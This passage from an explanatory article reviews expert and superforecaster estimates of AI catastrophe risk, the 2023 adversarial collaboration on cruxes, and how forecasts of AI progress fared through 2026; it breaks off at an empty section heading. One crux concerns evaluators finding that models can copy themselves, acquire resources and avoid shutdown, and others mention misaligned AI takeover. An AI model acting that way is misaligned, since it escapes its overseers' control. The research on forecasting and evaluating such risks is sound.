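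In a later version without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number offered, so they may have meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular probability. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried this with experts or superforecasters. Both groups are probably less suggestible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But if both groups overestimate very small risks, combining their estimates won't correct the error.

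### Why so few people changed their minds

The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33% before he saw the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he argues that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb it. He relies mainly on the account of Peter McCluskey, one of the more concerned superforecasters. McCluskey recalled that many of the others thought recent progress in AI was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did make progress with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, by pointing to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this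 century.

This fits Field's finding that experts who know less about AI safety research are less worried. But the institute has evidence that doubts about progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, it asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction risk rose to 1%, still a third of the 3% that experts gave without that assumption. The groups also made similar predictions about how AI would score on three standard tests in 2030. McCluskey replied that they may have disagreed about what good scores mean, with one side seeing general intelligence and the other seeing systems tuned for narrow tasks.

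Alexander's explanation also depends on the skeptics knowing less than the experts. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. In the institute's 2023 follow-up, people who spent much longer on AI alone still barely changed their estimates. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the superforecasters' low estimates, but it's hard to believe it explains most of them.

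Critics of the expert sample point to its links with effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, where concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An overrepresentation this large could substantially raise the experts' median estimate. As an extreme case, suppose that every expert who had attended gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't. The median expert would then be a non-attendee who was more worried than about 86% of the other non-attendees.

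The real effect is surely smaller, and attendance doesn't prove bias, because people who conclude that AI is dangerous may go to meetups to find others who agree. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the figure for AI experts may differ.

Selection could also have narrowed the gap between the groups, if many people with the strongest views on both sides stayed away. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the dangers. The makeup of the groups may explain where they started, but not why four months of argument had so little effect.

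Participants' accounts suggest that much of the argument was poor. One forecaster remembered someone predicting that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. Another wrote in the comments on the institute's announcement that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A third participant kept wanting to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. McCluskey thought the persuasion stages had covered most of what they could within a couple of weeks, but they lasted nearly three months and covered 59 questions.

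Karger, who followed the conversations as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing". Sometimes an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. These exchanges were unproductive. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

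But the Forecasting Research Institute also reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. This is the best evidence that low engagement doesn't fully explain why so few people were persuaded, but it isn't conclusive, because the people who argued most may have been the most committed to their views.

In the journal version of the study, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They say it would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people mostly look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also expected other people's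 long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were.

The first pattern doesn't require any bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of 2022 has no reason to predict anything dramatic by 2024. The second is a mistake, and it suggests that the most concerned participants overestimated how widely their views were shared. But they could have made this mistake about other forecasters whether or not they were right about AI.

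### A strong forecasting team with a much higher estimate

Some good forecasters see more danger from AI than the XPT superforecasters did. Thirteen forecasters from Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with an excellent record, together gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, takes over by 2100. The figure assumes that no other catastrophe happens before AI systems are capable enough to attempt a takeover.

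That is almost 12 times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, but the two questions are different. A takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the XPT, and AI could kill 10% of humanity without taking over, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Samotsvety's estimate also excludes futures in which some other disaster comes first. These differences prevent an exact comparison of the two groups, but they probably don't account for a factor of 12.

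Samotsvety isn't a random sample of good forecasters either. It's much smaller than the group of XPT superforecasters, and its members may have spent longer thinking about AI and may have been more concerned about it to begin with.

Metaculus is a public forecasting site whose combined forecasts have also done well in competitions. In the summer of 2022, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 6%, between the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%. By the summer of 2023, it had risen to 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog attributes the site's relatively high numbers partly to its popularity with people who already worry about existential risk.

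So people with strong records on short-range questions can still differ several-fold in their forecasts about AI. Similarly, when the Forecasting Research Institute later scored XPT participants' short-range forecasts, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, according to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

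## Why did eight weeks of structured debate leave the gap open?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT with a smaller study of AI risk alone, partly to see whether closer contact between the two sides and a stronger case for concern would bring their estimates together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds.

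### How the organizers set up the debate

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The organizers picked them for their well-argued forecasts and cooperative manner. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Several of them also had strong public forecasting records, so track record didn't separate the two groups cleanly.

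The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. With 11 people on each side, one or two can noticeably shift a median.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's online forum became combative. The skeptics also had background reading on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

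### Small changes, often for outside reasons

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, and the ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three credited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown stronger that spring after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. All three might well have made the same changes without joining the study. Of the others, one gave no reason and one had found that the record of *Homo sapiens* in wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought.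 The sixth credited the discussions, but had mainly moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which is a change of mind about the kind of disaster more than about its likelihood.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. One skeptic realized there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and so multiplied it by ten. This was sound reasoning, because a coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so anyone who expects to raise an estimate on average should raise it now. But this forecast had started at 0.000001%, and even after a second increase it was only 0.0001%.

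### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement, starting with poor engagement. At the end of the project, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the skeptics' case closely matched what the skeptics wrote: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone would be hard, and the arguments for danger were mostly theoretical. The skeptics could also explain the concerned group's case that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to align it reliably, and that competition might make developers careless.

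A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned case omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument was that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The skeptics may have learned the separate reasons for concern without absorbing how the other side combined them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since people can summarize an argument without fully grasping it, and the concerned participants spent less than half as long on the project as the skeptics. Still, after this much reading and conversation, lack of exposure no longer convincingly explains the skeptics' low estimates.

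### Which answers would change their minds by 2030?

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, their estimates should move closer as events show who was right. The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. They asked everyone how likely each event was and how their estimate of existential catastrophe would change if it happened.

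To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Let $p$ be someone's current estimate of the risk, $c$ the probability they give the crux, $p_1$ their estimate if it happens and $p_0$ their estimate if it doesn't. Coherence requires that

$$p = c\,p_1 + (1-c)\,p_0.$$

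In one example, a concerned participant gives a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and a 20% chance that a certain crux happens. The estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2% if the crux happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. These figures are coherent, because $0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\%$ is 25%.

The next step is to measure the size of each change. Rosenberg and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who now believes $a$ expects to improve their score, compared with continuing to say $b$, by

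$$D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The value of information is the average improvement over the two possible answers:

$$c\,D(p_1,p) + (1-c)\,D(p_0,p) = 0.2 \times 0.123 + 0.8 \times 0.0057 \approx 0.029.$$

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so resolving the crux is worth about 5% as much. The share is small because either answer to the crux would leave the person very unsure whether humanity survives the century, even though the answer would move their estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average.

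The example represents the best question for a typical concerned participant. The best question for a typical skeptic was worth nearly 10% as much as an oracle, although the skeptics had much less uncertainty to resolve.

The two groups found different questions informative. For the concerned group, the most valuable question about events by 2030 was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics' most valuable question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, rather than planning to copy their peers.

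Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes, including faster American economic growth and laws requiring safety tests. Another weak crux was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. But the median skeptic expected to learn nothing about existential risk from the answer, and the median concerned participant almost nothing.

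### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. A negative value means they expect to disagree more.

The best shared crux was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The typical pair on this question was a skeptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

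| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk of existential catastrophe now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael also disagree about how likely the finding is, so Rosenberg and colleagues combine their two probabilities into one of about 22%. The expected gap is then

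$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7,$$

which is 1 point, or a little under 5%, less than the current gap. The official figure is 5.35%, because Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The table shows why the effect is so small. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly reacts, so they end up further apart. All the expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael relaxes a little. Blake is less responsive than most skeptics. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

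Anyone with a very low estimate must expect small changes. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

A crux could close almost the whole gap. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people whose estimates are 1% and 40%, but who agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so they will agree once they find out. The real participants often disagreed about what an event would mean for the risk as well as whether it would happen.

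For example, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four saw no connection. Two concerned participants would move their risk estimates in opposite directions if it happened. "Vincent" would go to 60%, because AI powerful enough to transform the economy is probably powerful enough to destroy humanity. "Stella" would go to 1%, because the question counted only output from AI under human control, so growth on that scale would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

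These results depend on people predicting their own reactions, which they may not do well. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response. The organizers also asked how two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, would change participants' estimates. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When the organizers asked again and suggested spending an hour on the question, the group's median was 17%, lower than their median estimate if the disasters didn't happen.

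The wording of the cruxes also caused confusion. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell whether an AI would count as avoiding shutdown if its surviving copies could restart the others, or only if it broke into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder.

The study shows that no single question on the list would have resolved much of the disagreement. It doesn't show how much several surprising answers together would change people's estimates, because the organizers never asked about combinations.

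### Similar fears on different timescales

The third explanation, different expectations about the long run, has better support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics saying it would never happen.

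The skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, robots could lag behind software, and society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave the last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and human well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. These are the median probabilities of at least one such harm in each period.

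| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. The last row implies a 40% chance of severe harm within a thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, which is close given how far apart their answers to the main question were.

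The longer period explains only part of this agreement, because the definition of harm also changed. For harms before 2100, the broader definition alone reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5. But the gap in percentage points is larger for these harms (27 points) than for existential catastrophe (20 points), and it shrinks to 10 points only over the full thousand years. Many skeptics were therefore worried about AI, but expected the harm to come later or to stop short of extinction. The two groups would still give very different advice on what to do about AI this century.

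### Different ideas about what counts as evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups disagreed about how to reason about the future, whether or not the subject was AI. This could also explain why their expectations differed so much in the first place, which the first three explanations do not.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi observed that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning. Many of the concerned instead list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those probabilities. If each list has four items and each item has a 50% chance, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%, although both use the same arithmetic and the same uncertainty about each step. Almost all of the difference comes from which outcome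 each group thinks needs explaining.

The groups also looked to different precedents. Skeptics pointed out that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, that the world usually changes slowly, and that earlier scares, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, caused little harm. The concerned group thought a better comparison was the arrival of humans on most continents, which often led to the extinction of large mammals. Both sides could agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence while each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

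A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows how hard this was to overcome. Blake doubted that current safeguards were sufficient and wasn't sure people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a vast number of possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley accepted that the future would be full of surprises, but asked why 99% of them should leave humans alive. The call ended without an answer, and Wesley thought most of their disagreements couldn't be turned into forecasting questions.

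Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they prefer. The study can't settle this because it covered only one subject.

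### Can both sides be rational?

One might expect two reasonable people who share their evidence and know each other's conclusions to agree. Aumann (1976) proved a famous theorem to this effect in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. A prior is what someone believed before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

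The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event 70% and Ben gives it 40%. Ann's private information divides the situations compatible with what is common knowledge into groups. She must give the event 70% in every group, or her figure wouldn't be common knowledge, so her prior, averaged over the groups, gives it 70% across the whole set. By the same reasoning, Ben's prior gives it 40% across the same set, which is impossible if their priors are the same.

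Ann and Ben don't need to exchange their evidence for this to work. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that another person's opinion is itself a powerful summary of everything that person knows. At least one skeptic in the study reasoned this way and doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, but that raised it to only 0.02%.

The theorem doesn't show that the two groups were irrational, because they probably had different priors. A prior here includes both a starting estimate of the danger from AI and views about how often a persuasive argument turns out to be wrong.

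Suppose that a skeptic and a concerned person both start with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and then hear a convincing argument, with many steps, that the danger is real. Both think there was a 90% chance that someone would come up with such an argument if the danger were real. The skeptic thinks it was just as likely if the danger weren't real, because clever people can make a convincing case for almost anything. The argument is therefore no evidence for the skeptic, whose estimate stays at 1%. The concerned person thinks the chance of an argument this good was only 9% if the danger weren't real, so their odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of ten and their estimate goes to about 9%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, and each can know exactly what the other thinks and still have no reason to change their estimate.

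Rational people can therefore keep disagreeing, but that doesn't mean both priors are equally good. One commenter on the institute's summary argued that when an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people with excellent forecasting records, this is a strong sign that the argument is too weak to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. That is partly right, but a good record on short-range questions is weaker evidence that someone knows how far to trust theory when predicting something unprecedented.

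Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the different standards of evidence may come from a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, social incentives and personality. To the extent that they come from personality, both sides have reason to be less confident, because being born cautious or adventurous isn't evidence about AI.

### Temperament might matter, but nobody measured it

The study didn't measure temperament, so it can't show whether default-success reasoning comes from dispositional optimism. The two sound a lot alike, since this reasoning treats a good outcome as normal and a bad one as needing a special explanation. But a pessimist could reason the same way after studying how often predictions of doom have failed.

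The organizers noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and emailed more, and they wondered whether skeptics were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. These impressions are based on 22 people, and neither trait is the same as optimism.

The skeptics' comments also don't suggest they were especially cheerful about AI. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

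## Who has forecast AI better so far, and have the groups moved closer?

Four months of debate in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023 left the two sides far apart on AI risk. Since then, many nearer-term questions have resolved, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened. Experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters have, but both groups underestimated it. Neither group's record helps much in judging the long-term danger.

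### The first XPT questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 XPT questions on AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants had underestimated AI on four measures. Three were standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

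| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But all four events happened, so anyone who gave higher probabilities would score better on them, whether from insight or from believing every bold claim about technology.

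The four results are also closely related, since progress in language models contributed to all of them, and this makes them weaker evidence than they seem. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which favors the experts by 65 to 1. At the other extreme, if an AI good enough for Olympiad gold were certain to do this well on the other three tests, the chance of all four would be the chance of the gold medal alone, and the results would favor the experts by less than 4 to 1.

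Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

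The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have expected more because specialists tend to predict large changes in their own field. If so, the experts' better record on AI is partly luck, because AI happened to change a lot.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

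But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done terribly on the questions about AI tests, so its success must have come from the other questions.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

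### Accuracy did not go with either view of the risk

The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-range forecasts would show whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

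The data don't support the idea that either skeptics or the concerned hold their views on AI risk because they have better judgment in general. If one group did, the most accurate participants should have leaned toward that group's estimates.

They don't rule out either one, though. A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and that noise pulls its correlations toward zero. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. On the four AI results alone, the comparison would probably look better for the concerned, because the experts gave higher probabilities both to rapid progress and to catastrophe. But that comparison would rest on four closely related events, and on the assumption that someone who can predict a test score three years ahead can also predict what AI will do to humanity over 78 years.

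More questions resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Why underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating risk

It's tempting to conclude that people who were wrong about AI's abilities must be wrong about its dangers. To see why this doesn't follow, let $f$ be the probability of fast progress, $r_F$ the risk of catastrophe if progress is fast, and $r_S$ the risk if it is slow. The overall risk is

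$$R = f\,r_F + (1-f)\,r_S.$$

Suppose a skeptic thinks fast progress has a 10% chance and would bring a 5% risk, and that slow progress is harmless. Their estimate of the overall risk is 0.5%. If the correct figures were instead 90% and 0.5%, the overall risk would be 0.45%. The skeptic would have badly underestimated the chance of fast progress but slightly overestimated the overall risk.

The resolved questions provide evidence about $f$ but almost none about $r_F$, where much of the disagreement lies. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, the XPT superforecasters put the risk of extinction at only a third of the experts' estimate.

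If AI progresses quickly, the risk depends on how companies, governments and the public respond, and people who forecast technology well may not forecast politics well. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Most of its technical forecasts held up, according to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026). Chatbots came first, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. Kokotajlo's forecasts about politics and culture were much less accurate. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI that changed people's political views.

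Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a later scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo wrote with a team. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but its prediction that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026 was wrong.

Faster progress is still some reason to raise an estimate of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the June 2026 LEAP survey, forecasters with high and low estimates both wrote that rapid progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe the harm would be, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Anyone who didn't expect AI to progress so fast should therefore probably be more worried than before, but how much more depends on beliefs that no test score has confirmed or refuted.

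### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. The group was more concerned than respondents in most surveys and expected much faster progress.

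| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
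| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They were almost exactly right on two tests, but predicted too little progress on two others and too much on one. They greatly underestimated revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in a year, and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. The most concerned XPT participants similarly overestimated how worried other forecasters were.

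The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which OpenAI did. Many respondents doubted that models could invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating also covered meaningful help for people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated the models' ability to provide it.

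These forecasts look far better than the XPT's, but the comparison isn't fair. The survey asked about a single year, and some respondents had already seen the results of o3, an OpenAI model that had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. XPT participants had to forecast about three years ahead, and they did so before ChatGPT existed.

In the survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think, as the economist Ege Erdil does, that full automation is decades away, because scores are a poor measure of how close it is.

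### The record to late 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a small amount.

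FrontierMath is the clearest example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. Todd, also a LEAP panelist, had forecast 97% for 2030 and considered that bullish. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel, and AI reached 53% a year early.

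Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion a year in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted revenue of only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Other forecasts were about right or too fast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. *AI 2027* had a low revenue figure, but overall, events have moved at only 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

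Some well-known predictions were clearly premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among the five predictions it had settled by September. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that it would be writing 90% of code that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold. These aren't a representative sample, because the site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are rarely moderate.

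Todd gives two reasons why forecasts underestimated AI progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. People may also misread low test scores. If a score keeps doubling over equal periods, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks minor.

If everyone's forecasts depended on one uncertain trend, as the first reason suggests, a dozen misses in the same direction might amount to a single piece of bad luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that some forecasting experts don't think there is a problem. But he also observes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI every year. That is harder to put down to luck, because they had the chance to correct for their earlier misses.

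### Almost nobody expected a Millennium Prize problem to fall so soon

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems as the most important open questions in mathematics. People had solved only one by 2025. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved another the month before, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years.

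Few forecasters expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for such a result was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, only months beforehand, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

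LEAP's experts did better than the 2024 survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The events of 2026 don't contradict that figure, but if the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so a solution within roughly a year would still be a big surprise. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

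In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave an achievement like the Navier–Stokes proof twice the chance of happening by 2030 that the concerned group did. If the proof holds up, the skeptics were closer to the truth on this question. But neither group had expected to learn much about existential risk from the answer, so even a confirmed proof should change their disagreement about that risk very little.

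### Did events narrow the gap?

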